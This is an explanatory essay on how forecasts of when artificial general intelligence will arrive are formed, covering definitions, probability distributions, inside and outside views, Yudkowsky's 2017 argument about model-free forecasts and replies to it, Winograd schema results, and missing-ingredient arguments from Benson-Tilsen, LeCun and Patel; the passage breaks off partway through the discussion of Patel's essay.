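# AGI timelines with and without a model of progress: how forecasts of near and distant AGI are formed

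## What a timeline forecast is and what counts as a model of progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Current timelines differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts leaders of frontier AI laboratories among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. The median expert on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 said 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 early in 2026, based on criteria that are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI.

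In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, claimed that most confident views that AGI is near or far away are not based on any model of machine-learning progress. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as a model, since people use the word for anything from a page of equations to a hunch they can argue for.

### What "AGI by 2032" leaves out

The forecast "AGI by 2032" leaves out what would count as AGI, how likely it is to arrive by then, and what conditions must hold in the meantime.

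Sarma and colleagues, in a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the authors checked, list eight definitions of AGI and related terms in use. OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" has to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, which must rival that of the Industrial Revolution, rather than by its abilities. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes its own timeline model, reports in its post *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI academics was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the point at which all human occupations become fully automatable.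 Even a single term can be defined inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues call the 2047 milestone "high-level machine intelligence", which they describe in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as systems that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a much less demanding standard.

Forecasters who agree on what AGI is may also be predicting different events. The RAND review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

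The date needs a probability too, and a full forecast is a distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. Forecasters often report three points of it. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published such a distribution, apparently for the full automation of coding at an AI company (he has revised it since). He gave a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive by mid-2027 (the 10th percentile), a 50% chance by mid-2032 (the 50th percentile, or median) and a 90% chance by 2085 (the 90th percentile), which left a 10% chance that it would come later or never. People usually quote only the median, which leaves out how lopsided his distribution was, with five years between the 10th percentile and the median and more than fifty between the median and the 90th. Another forecaster with the same median might put the 90th percentile at 2036,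 and the two would disagree sharply about how to plan for the 2040s. (A forecaster's median is different from the "median expert", who is the person in the middle when experts' answers are sorted by date.) A forecast is confident when it gives almost no probability to some stretch of years, either the next ten or everything after them, so "50% by 2032" doesn't by itself express a confident view.

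A timeline forecast also depends on whether it allows for governments slowing AI down. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had never made clear whether its dates did. Its supplementary material implied that they did, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed the opposite. The project now forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The two readings can give very different figures. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032 if governments don't intervene and 10% if they do, and thinks intervention 30% likely. Her unconditional figure is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%, and her unconditional median falls some way after 2032. If she reports 50% and a colleague reports an unconditional 38%, they may still agree.

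### From intuition to explicit model

Very different processes can produce the same distribution. An explicit model consists of written assumptions and rules from which another person could recompute the forecast. An implicit model is a causal picture that the forecaster has not written down but can use to answer questions she has not met before. Intuition is a judgement of timing whose steps the forecaster cannot state. These are points on a scale, and many forecasts fall between them.

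Epstein (2008) argued in *Why Model?* that anyone who ventures a projection, of an epidemic or a war for instance, is already running a model. The model is usually implicit, so its assumptions are hidden and nobody has tested whether they are consistent or how they relate to data. On this view people choose only whether to write their models down, so no forecaster belongs at the lower end of the scale and Yudkowsky's claim is false by definition. That conclusion seems too quick, because someone can feel strongly that AGI is ten years off and be unable to say whether halving the world's supply of AI chips would make it eleven years or thirty. She has an implicit model if one stable causal picture yields all her answers. If she has to consult a fresh feeling for each new question, "intuition" is the more accurate word. The border is blurry, and people probably cross it in the middle of a conversation.

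Epstein argues more persuasively that writing a model down lets other people replicate its results and vary its inputs over a wide range to find out which ones matter (a sensitivity analysis). He did not see how to do a sensitivity analysis with a model in the head. A written model can still be false or fail to yield a date. As he pointed out, plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict the time and place of the next one. A good theory of machine learning could likewise explain progress without predicting when AGI will arrive.

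Forecasters who use an explicit model still rely on intuition. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameter values rest on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters then use further judgement to adjust the model's output before they state a date.

Three quantities recur in explicit models of AI progress. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself runs. Effective compute is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so four times the computation with algorithms twice as efficient gives eight times the effective compute. Coding uplift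 is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. At an uplift of 2, they finish two days' work in one.

### Inside views, outside views and numbers

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from psychology. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, in which people anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past. People sometimes use the two terms to mean having a model of progress and lacking one, which is a different distinction.

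In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman described where the distinction came from. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman called the accuracy of that outside view a fluke, and based his case on the more general argument that a well-chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

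Fox's forecast used no theory of how people write textbooks, but anyone with his list of teams could have recomputed it. The team had a rough theory, based on how many chapters were left and how long each would take, and its forecast was less accurate. Whether a forecast is explicit is separate from whether it takes the inside view, and this is also true of AGI forecasts. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed forecasts of transformative AI and found quantitative models that took the inside view and others that took the outside view. Ajeya Cotra's inside-view model, which starts from estimates of the human brain's computation, had a median of 2052, and the outside-view models gave later dates.

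In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, asked people to stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". He had heard "outside view" used for too many things, from expert surveys to the feeling that AGI sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model is on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of inside views.

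Numbers are also an unreliable sign of a model. Anyone can attach "50%" to a feeling, and Kokotajlo warned that people say "my model is" when they only mean "I think". But a purely verbal argument can meet the full definition of an explicit model. For example, someone might argue that AGI needs a training run too large for any existing data centre, that the first data centre of the right size will open in 2030, and that training and testing will then take two years. A reader can check each step, and if the opening slips to 2033, the forecast moves from 2032 to 2035.

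### Four people who say "50% by 2032"

In October 2026, four colleagues could each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2032, on the same definition and the same condition. Their forecasts could still differ in whether someone else could recompute the date, which observation would change it, and what would have to happen before 2032 for the forecaster to admit a mistake.

Ana fitted a curve that starts from a 50% time horizon of 16 hours for the best current systems and doubles every seven months. She judges that AGI needs a horizon of about four working years, or roughly 8,000 hours. Nine doublings turn 16 hours into 8,192 and take 63 months, which leads to January 2032. She treats that date as her median and varies the inputs to get the rest of her distribution. Anyone can redo the calculation with different inputs. For example, a doubling time of four months gives October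 2029. She can therefore say beforehand how far a new measurement of the doubling time would move her date. Her forecast can also be tested before 2032, because her curve reaches about one working month in October 2028. She will have been wrong if the best systems at that point still fail most tasks that take a person a week.

The weak point in Ana's forecast is the four-year threshold, which she did not derive from data. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project in December 2025, was unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough even to automate coding, or whether that would require a horizon of a hundred years. Ana's calculation gives October 2028 with a threshold of one month and autumn 2034 with a threshold of a hundred working years. She also cannot estimate how a chip shortage would affect the date, because her curve does not include chips.

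Ben reasons from a rough causal picture in which more computation and better algorithms take current methods most of the way to AGI, but AGI also needs systems that keep learning on the job. He expects some laboratory to build such a system around 2029, and he allows a few more years to make it reliable. Nobody else could derive his date of 2032 from this, because "around" and "a few" are too imprecise, and Ben himself might say 2033 next week. But he knows what would change his forecast. A convincing demonstration in 2027 would bring his date forward by about two years, and a chip shortage would push it back. He also rules out AGI before anyone has shown a system that learns on the job. Ana's curve is easier to recompute, but Ben can answer more questions with his picture. If he wrote it down with a probability for each step, it would become an explicit model with much the same content.

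Chloe, who has worked in machine learning for fifteen years, forecasts AGI in 2032 because that date feels right to her. Neither she nor anyone else can recompute it. A striking new system would probably change her mind, but she cannot say beforehand which system or by how much, and she can name nothing that her view rules out. Her forecast may still have value. Kokotajlo distinguished a wild guess, which would have come out differently yesterday, from an intuition that has stayed stable through a lot of thought, and he has said that one of his more successful forecasts, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was "basically entirely intuition-based". But outsiders can judge Chloe only by her record, and because she cannot have a record on AGI until it arrives, they have to rely on her record on nearer questions.

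David asked the other three for their dates and took the middle one. Anyone can recompute his date from theirs, but nothing in the calculation is about AI. He would change it only if their opinions changed, and his forecast rules out nothing that theirs don't. Someone who hears four forecasts of 2032 should count at most three as independent, and fewer if Chloe formed her feeling over lunches with Ben. David can also miss changes in the others' reasoning. If Ana corrects her doubling time and moves to 2029, the middle date is still 2032, so David keeps repeating it even though the only written argument behind it now gives a different date.

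## The claim that most AGI forecasts rest on no model

Some people in 2017 held that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on making it safe, and that the work should start once there were clearer signs. Yudkowsky (2017) replied in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign would ever be clear enough. People leave a building when the alarm rings because everyone then knows that everyone else has heard it, but he expected evidence about AGI to stay open to dispute until very near the end. As his fifth argument against waiting, he argued that most talk of AGI being far away or near rests on no model at all, rather than on a bad one ("I think we're looking at no models").

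### A question at a conference

Yudkowsky supported this with a story about a conference he attended, where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others stayed quiet. From the audience, he asked the panel for the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two people answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI being decades away. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a language test on which the best recent score was between 50% and 70%, and was "quite confident" that no technique would reach 80% or 90% within two years.

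A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, or because it is too small. Readers see at once that "it" means the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. An AI system gets one version and chooses between two answers, so guessing scores 50%. People usually score above 90%.

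Yudkowsky did not name the conference, but it was probably the Beneficial AI meeting of January 2017, which he attended. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists an eight-person panel on human-level AI on 7 January that included Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky mentions that Hassabis was present. He also refers to a paper whose latest possible submission date was 44 days after the event. Counted from 7 January, that is 20 February, the extended deadline for papers at that year's IJCAI, a major AI conference. If this is right, the two years ended on 7 January 2019.

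Yudkowsky did not set his argument out in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Anyone who is confident that AGI won't arrive within ten years needs a model of progress that rules things out over ten years.
2. A model that can do that should also rule out much lesser feats over two years.
3. The panellists had no such feats ready when he asked.
4. So no model had produced their confidence.

Yudkowsky thought that the panellists spent the silence consulting whatever rough models they had, and that most of them knew the field well enough to see how little those models ruled out. But a model first consulted after the question can't have produced what a panellist said before it. Yudkowsky thought researchers say "decades" largely because their colleagues want to hear it.

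This is thin evidence for a claim about most forecasts. It comes from one question to one panel, and the only account is from Yudkowsky, who asked it. It also covers only forecasts of distant AGI. Yudkowsky doesn't describe asking a matching question of people who expect AGI soon, for example to name the most modest feat that must appear within two years if they are right. Of the four imaginary colleagues who each gave AGI a 50% chance by 2032, Ana could answer that question from her curve, but Chloe, who goes by feel, could not. Yudkowsky's claim is in effect that most forecasters, whether they expect AGI soon or much later, go by feel as Chloe does.

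### What the silence can show

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about rationality and AI, published a reply on 17 October 2017. He agreed that most discussion of AGI did not use models, and that the panel had given no good reasons for expecting AGI to be far away. But he called it entirely unfair to use the panel's reaction as evidence.

He imagined having a perfectly detailed model of future AI. If asked for the chance that machine learning could put away the dishes within two years, he would do some maths and answer 3.74%. Yudkowsky's question is much harder, because answering it means finding the least impressive of all the feats that anyone could name. The forecaster first has to decide what "very confident" means, since people use it for anything from under 90% to over 99%, and whether "impressive" means difficult for researchers or striking to the public. Then she has to think of candidates,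 estimate each one and pick the least impressive one that meets her standard of confidence, so nobody would have an answer ready unless they expected the question. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who has a doctorate in physics, said that just parsing the question would take a long time.

Answering in public also puts a panellist's reputation at risk. If she says that no system will reach 80% on Winograd schemas and the best one reaches 78%, she will look as if she misjudged and got lucky. If she names a feat that she really is 98% sure won't be achieved, most listeners will find her hopelessly cautious, and a 98% estimate made on the spot is probably unreliable anyway. Naming a feat may even make it more likely to be achieved. Yudkowsky remarked that if anyone had named something insufficiently impossible, Hassabis would have had DeepMind go and do it, and Mowshowitz counted this as another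 thing a careful forecaster would have to adjust for before answering. So a panellist with an excellent model and some concern for her reputation might well have said nothing.

A panellist's silence is still evidence that he has no model, though probably weak evidence. Suppose a panellist without a model would stay silent 90% of the time, and one with a good model would stay silent 60% of the time for the reasons Mowshowitz gave. Someone who initially thought a panellist equally likely to have a model or not should, after he stays silent, put the probability that he has none at 60%. These figures are invented, but the two rates would have to be much further apart for silence to be conclusive.

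One of Mowshowitz's readers defended the question on other grounds. He thought influential people at the meeting were deciding what to do about AI, so what they said on stage could matter for years. He granted that the question was partly rhetorical but thought it worth asking, because people who confidently say AGI is far away should have reasons for saying so. He seems right that the panellists should give their audience reasons, but that doesn't show whether they had a model, which is what Yudkowsky was trying to establish.

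It was a good kind of question, because someone with even an implicit model should be able to work out an answer, but it should not have tested how quickly they could do so. Giving people an evening to think and a promise of anonymity would have removed most of Mowshowitz's objections. A commenter on the essay who helped run surveys of machine-learning researchers suggested a similar approach, which was to ask the researchers in a survey what they were confident nobody would achieve in a given number of years, and to follow up later.

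### Whether a ten-year forecast has to rule out anything in two

A forecaster can be confident about the next ten years without a model. Another commenter on the essay described his earlier view as a nearly even spread of probability over the next century, with 5% left for later dates. That puts about 0.95% on each year and 9.5% on the next ten, so he was over 90% sure that AGI would not arrive within the decade, without having ruled out any particular feat. The ten-year figure depends heavily on his choice of a century, since the same 95% spread over thirty years would put 32% on the next ten. His distribution also gives AGI a 28.5% chance of arriving within thirty years, which is too high to support saying that AGI is of course very far off, the kind of statement Yudkowsky heard from the panel.

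Someone with a model who rules something out within ten years must also rule it out within two. The shorter period should exclude other things as well, but there is no guarantee that any of the excluded things will be modest. Mowshowitz listed several views on which AGI is decades away: that each advance will take exponentially more effort than the last, that companies improve whatever sells or scores well and this path doesn't lead to AGI, or that AGI needs an entirely different type of thought from anything in machine learning. Most of these views, he said, imply little about the next two years beyond an upper limit that progress was never going to reach. He once watched two well-informed people carefully work through a disagreement about timelines without discussing short-term predictions.

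One of Yudkowsky's readers compared this to climate science, which can project the climate decades ahead without being able to forecast the weather. The comparison only partly fits, because climate is an average, which smooths out the errors that spoil a weather forecast. The arrival of AGI is a single event, and someone who knows the trend well could still misdate it by many years. Climate scientists can also rule some things out in the short run, such as a five-degree fall in the global average temperature over the next two years, barring a catastrophe. A long-range view of AI should rule something out too, even if the answer to Yudkowsky's question is "nothing much short of AGI itself". By his account, nobody on the panel said that.

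Another of Mowshowitz's readers thought he had been too easy on these views. This reader argued that a model is only as strong as the outcomes it rules out, and he considered how a forecaster who expects AGI to be distant might respond to news. If she keeps her date both when AI succeeds at something hard and when it fails, no evidence can count against her forecast. If she moves her date back after failures but never forward after successes, she breaks a rule of probability, because her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold after the news. Suppose she gives AGI by 2050 a 50% chance. She thinks it 30% likely that the next big project will disappoint, which would lower her estimate to 40%. A success then has to raise it to about 54%, since 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 54.3% ≈ 50%. If a success would leave her at 50%, her estimate today should be 47%.

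The same reader was suspicious of forecasters who respond to an achievement by deciding that the task was easier than it had looked, since they could say that about any achievement. But such forecasters are sometimes right, and Yudkowsky reasoned this way himself. He thought that people had mostly learned from Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion that a computer can play chess without techniques that generalise. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, because its techniques looked fairly general. Mowshowitz also wanted people to change their estimates after such results, but not by much.

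A fair discount is easier to tell from an excuse if the forecaster announced it beforehand. In February 2011, when the Winograd schema test was new, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who had written most of its sentences, that he expected clever engineers to find brute-force techniques for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, concluded in 2022 that Hofstadter had been right, and reported that systems which chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the right explanation for it. Their conclusion applies to the systems of the time, and one of them, Gary Marcus, is a well-known critic of the methods behind those systems. Still, Hofstadter had said in advance which success would not impress him. His view gave no date, but a system that passed the test and could also explain its answers would have counted against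 it.

### Ten missing abilities

A forecaster can be confident that AGI is far off without being able to name any single ability that she is confident AI will still lack. Suppose she thinks that AGI needs ten abilities which no system has today, and that each has a 20% chance of still being missing in ten years. She expects each one to arrive by then, but AGI needs all ten. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them arrive is 0.8^10, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that at least one is missing.

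She might also be silent when asked Yudkowsky's two-year question, which is about a single ability. Suppose that each of the ten abilities has a 70% chance of still being missing in two years. She can't be very confident that any particular one will be missing. But the chance that all ten will exist is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million, so she is practically certain that AGI is more than two years away. In the same way, someone can be sure that at least one train on a busy line will run late this week without being sure about any particular train.

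The 89% figure assumes that the ten abilities are independent. If they would all come from a single discovery instead, the chance that any of them is still missing in ten years is only 20%. The forecaster now expects AGI within the decade, even though she hasn't changed her estimate for any single ability.

Intermediate cases are probably more realistic. For example, there might be two equally likely futures, a fast one in which each ability has a 5% chance of still being missing and a slow one in which each has a 35% chance, with the abilities independent within each future. The average for each ability is still 20%, but the chance that at least one is missing is 69%. The result also depends on the number of abilities and the probability assigned to each. Five independent abilities at 20% each give 67%, and ten at 10% each give 65%. A forecaster who wants to be 89% sure therefore has to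 justify the list, the 20% estimate and the assumption of independence, but people who argue from missing abilities tend to focus on justifying the list.

Two comments on the essay are relevant to independence. One commenter, whom others called Sarah, worked on applications of machine learning and thought AI was further away than Yudkowsky did. She saw steady progress "more or less one domain at a time", and very little ability to transfer what a system had learned on one problem to another. If that were still true, it would favour independence, because success in one domain would do little for the rest. A second commenter thought it unlikely that an AI would gain all the traits it needed in the same version. That is plausible, but it supports independence less than it may seem to, because abilities can arrive years apart and still depend on the same budgets and supply of chips, so a shortage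 would delay them all.

Other evidence suggests that progress on different abilities can have a common cause. Kocijan and colleagues list a system from late 2019, built on a language model trained further on similar problems, which scored 90.1% on the main set of Winograd sentences, 87.5% on a set of pronoun problems taken from books and newspapers, and 79.1% on a much larger set written by crowd workers. These tests are very similar, so the results are weak evidence about abilities as different as reading and handling crockery. Later progress is stronger evidence, because laboratories have used much the same kind of training to build systems that translate, program and do mathematics. This suggests that many of the abilities on a list drawn up in 2017 had a common cause. Household robots have improved more slowly, so that cause may not apply to everything on the list.

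This example shows that a confident far view can be coherent, but not that the panel held one. The forecaster has a small explicit model, and given a minute to think she could have told Yudkowsky that no single feat was impossible but that she doubted all ten would come. Sarah's view may be more typical. She expected AGI to be far off because of what she had seen of progress, and also on the theory that intelligence needs something more like concepts than the pattern recognition of neural networks. She admitted that most of her intuitions did not come with dates, and that the dates she gave when pressed had turned out to contradict each other. She had the beginnings of an implicit model but couldn't get a date from it, so Yudkowsky's claim seems to hold for her dates but not for her reasons for doubting that AGI was near.

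### What became of the two feats

The dishwasher forecast held, since in January 2019 nobody could buy a robot that reliably put away a household's dishes. It is harder to say when the feat became possible, because the panellist did not specify the kitchen, the speed or the acceptable rate of breakage. In September 2025 the robot maker Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, and in January 2026 it showed one unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, which the company says it did without human control. These demonstrations show that a robot can do the job at least once, but not how often it drops a plate or how it would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen. If we generously count them as success, the feat took about nine years.

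The Winograd forecast is easier to check, because Kocijan and colleagues give scores and dates. The result "in the 50, 60% range" was probably the 58% scored by the best of six systems at a 2016 contest. That contest used sixty pronoun problems from a related collection, and the same system got 52.8% on the main set of 273 Winograd sentences, barely better than guessing. Yudkowsky's essay also mentions a later paper that reached 70%. This is probably the 70% that Kocijan and colleagues list for 2017, which came from a modified version of the main set. Such versions were usually hand-picked, and scores on them did not always carry over to the rest of the sentences.

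| Date | Best result reported | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | Related pronoun problems |
| 2017 | 70% | Modified version of the main set |
| 2018 | 63.7% | Main set |
| *7 January 2019* | *Probable end of the two years* | |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | Main set |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | Variant that asks whether one sentence follows from another |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | Main set |

So the panellist was right. When the two years ended, the best score on the main set was still more than 16 points short of 80%. But a system passed 80% on the variant five months later, and another passed it on the main set ten months later, so a three-year version of the forecast would have been wrong. The scores up to the end of 2018 gave little warning of the jump, because it came from large language models pre-trained on huge amounts of text. As late as 2018, systems built on BERT, one such model, had done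 no better on the variant than a program that always gives the most common answer.

That history fits Yudkowsky's view that experts can see about two years ahead in machine learning and not much further. It also reflects well on the panellist, who forecast no more than two years ahead and was only "quite confident" about those. But it doesn't show whether the forecast was based on a model. The panellist gave the current score and a limit but, by Yudkowsky's account, no reason why progress should be slow. Someone who assumed that the next two years would look like the last two would have said the same.

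According to Kocijan and colleagues, the test's creators had gone further, believing that a system that could solve Winograd schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense, and that artificial agents capable of tasks thought unique to human intelligence would then be within reach. People use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, and the creators had assumed that a machine would have to do the same. When scores passed 90%, they decided that the test had been a poor stand-in for common sense and that the problem of common sense remained unsolved.

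A forecaster with common sense on her list of ten missing abilities would have faced the same choice in 2019. If she kept it on the list, she needed to say what would persuade her to remove it. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models have since become good at both, so anyone who accepted those tests in 2022 should have moved their AGI date earlier by now.

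## How people become confident that AGI is far off

People who say publicly that AGI is decades away mostly argue in one of two ways. Some argue from their experience of building or using AI systems, which they find hard to improve and often stupid. Others name an idea or ability that current methods lack and expect researchers to need a long time to find it. This missing-ingredient argument is easier to develop into a model of progress than an argument from experience, which describes the present but not how fast it is changing.

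### Arguing from the day's work

Yudkowsky found that popular articles by heads of AI laboratories and similar people gave three prominent reasons for thinking that AGI was decades away. The writers did not know how to build it with present technology. They knew how much work went into existing AI results and thought the public did not. And they had spent enough time with AI systems to see how stupid the systems still were.

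Thirty years before AGI arrives, a researcher would not see how to build it. Three years before, she probably still wouldn't, unless she worked on the project that was about to succeed. Suppose she would say "I don't see how" 95% of the time if AGI were thirty years off and 85% of the time if it were five years off. Someone who thought the two dates equally likely should raise the probability of the later one only from 50% to 53% after hearing her say it. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the date depends on the people who know the most and have the best ideas, while most people who comment on it have average knowledge. Her failure to see how is good evidence that AGI is far off only if she knows that the leading teams don't see how either.

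The difficulty of the work is also a poor guide because tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one computer-science graduate can do in a week what the whole research community could once barely do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years, which matched his own impression. A researcher who spends months on a result is judging its difficulty with this year's chips and software. Her work will always feel hard, because nobody pays her to do what a student can do in a week. But the five-year figure only covers feats that somebody has already managed. AGI depends on feats that nobody has managed yet, so the figure gives no reason to expect it soon.

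The stupidity of current systems is better evidence, because it is at least a fact about the systems. But a single observation doesn't show how fast they are improving. Someone who listed a hundred stupid mistakes and checked each year how many had disappeared would have the start of a model of progress. If a third of the remaining mistakes disappeared each year, fewer than two would be left after ten years. The model would also have to allow for mistakes nobody had thought to list, since harder tasks expose new ones.

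### Wright, Fermi and Rutherford

Yudkowsky used historical examples to show that even the people closest to a breakthrough can think it is far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine" in 1933. Physicists at the time had to split atoms by laboriously bombarding them with particles, and Yudkowsky compared Rutherford's dismissal to the complaint that outsiders don't know how hard AI research is.

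The philosopher Toby Ord used the same cases in his book *The Precipice*. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agreed with much of what both men concluded but thought the cases were less clear than they had suggested. The evidence for Wright's forecast is a speech he gave in 1908. He may have embellished or misremembered the story, or he may have said "fifty years" in a moment of frustration. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, said ten percent. Events that a careful forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this may not have been a mistake. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy irritated another physicist, Leo Szilard, into looking for a way to release it, so the forecast helped to bring about its own failure. Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon.

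None of this shows that the stories are false. One reader replied that every fact Aird had checked was accurate, and that he had offered only speculation against the Wright story. Another argued that Fermi's 10% estimate didn't help much. If experts who privately believe 10% say "remote" in public, their listeners are no better informed than if the experts had been wrong. And if Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible so soon before he produced one, he must have lacked most of the information he needed to judge.

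Aird's objection to how the cases were chosen is harder to answer. He counted four, including the development of nuclear weapons as a whole, and suspected that Ord and Yudkowsky had picked them because they suited the argument. Someone looking for expert mistakes could have found four almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1%. Yudkowsky granted that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. The cases therefore refute the claim that AGI must be far off because the best researchers can't see it coming, but they don't show how often such researchers are wrong. Measuring that would require collecting old forecasts without knowing how they had turned out.

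### Ideas that nobody has had yet

A missing-ingredient argument needs a claim about what AGI requires. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski, put his version in steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Computers don't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't by chance a bridge.
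3. There is no strong body of evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. People should therefore be fairly uncertain about how far away AGI is.
5. Someone that uncertain should spread their probability over many years, so AGI is unlikely to come very soon.

Benson-Tilsen supported the first step with the history of the human mind. Evolution found the necessary ideas by searching for an enormous time and varying many features of the design at once. It also had a rich signal of success, namely how well a mind grew from years of seeing, moving and playing. Human researchers have few such ideas, and he was not impressed by those they have.

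His third step depends on how much to infer from the abilities of language models. He thought they did poorly on really new or creative tasks and needed far more data than people do. In his view, a person with all of a language model's knowledge could also do many things that the model can't. He contrasted the models with children, who mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the idea. His earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), describes the common mistake of judging a language model's abilities as if it were a person. When a person talks sensibly about an area of mathematics, listeners can infer that she would recognise the same structure in a new setting. He thought this inference fails for language models because their makers train them to do well on short tasks that are easy to score and have plenty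 of examples.

Demski agreed about most of these weaknesses but doubted that they were fundamental. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in which researchers had trained models on about as much language as a person encounters and had reached the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same data. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than current models, so he didn't see the point. The result shows that a model can learn some language from about as much data as a person gets, but not that it can learn as much as a child does.

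Another objection is that researchers may not need to come up with all the missing ideas themselves, because a large enough training run might produce them. Training has already produced systems far more complicated than anything their makers understood, and evolution produced minds with no understanding at all. Benson-Tilsen doubted that training would be enough, partly because the data contain so little about how people think. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts, so a model trained on proofs gets very little information about how anyone discovered them. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether training can recover methods of thought from their results. If it can, the number of ideas that researchers still lack matters much less.

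The last step is weaker than it looks, because there is more than one way to be uncertain. Spreading the probability evenly over a century, as the commenter on Yudkowsky's essay does, makes AGI unlikely within the next decade. But a forecaster might be so unsure that she gives equal probability to each doubling of the wait (1–2 years, 2–4 years, and so on up to 64–128 years), which implies a 43% chance of AGI within eight years. To conclude that AGI is distant, Benson-Tilsen needs a reason to think the missing ideas are numerous or slow to find.

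### From a missing ingredient to a date

To turn a missing-ingredient argument into a model, a forecaster would need a list of the ingredients, a test that shows when each has arrived, and an estimate of how fast researchers solve problems of that kind. Most people who make the argument supply only some of these.

Yann LeCun, who helped to invent the neural networks behind modern image recognition, said in Paris on 16 September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He thinks the missing ingredient is a "world model", which learns to represent its surroundings and predict what will happen in them, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word. In Seoul on 12 October he said that nobody had built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or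 a car that drives itself everywhere without human help, though any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. He thought language models were good at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, while most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

LeCun has a stake in the answer. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. None of these statements includes a date for AGI, and his argument doesn't imply one. If world models are the missing ingredient and a laboratory gets them working in 2028, AGI could come soon after. An article in early 2025 quoted LeCun himself as expecting AGI in "several years".

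The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a more complete version in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models to help with his show. He rated them five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts, and complained mainly that they didn't improve with practice. He could correct a model's paragraphs until it began to write the way he wanted, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one.

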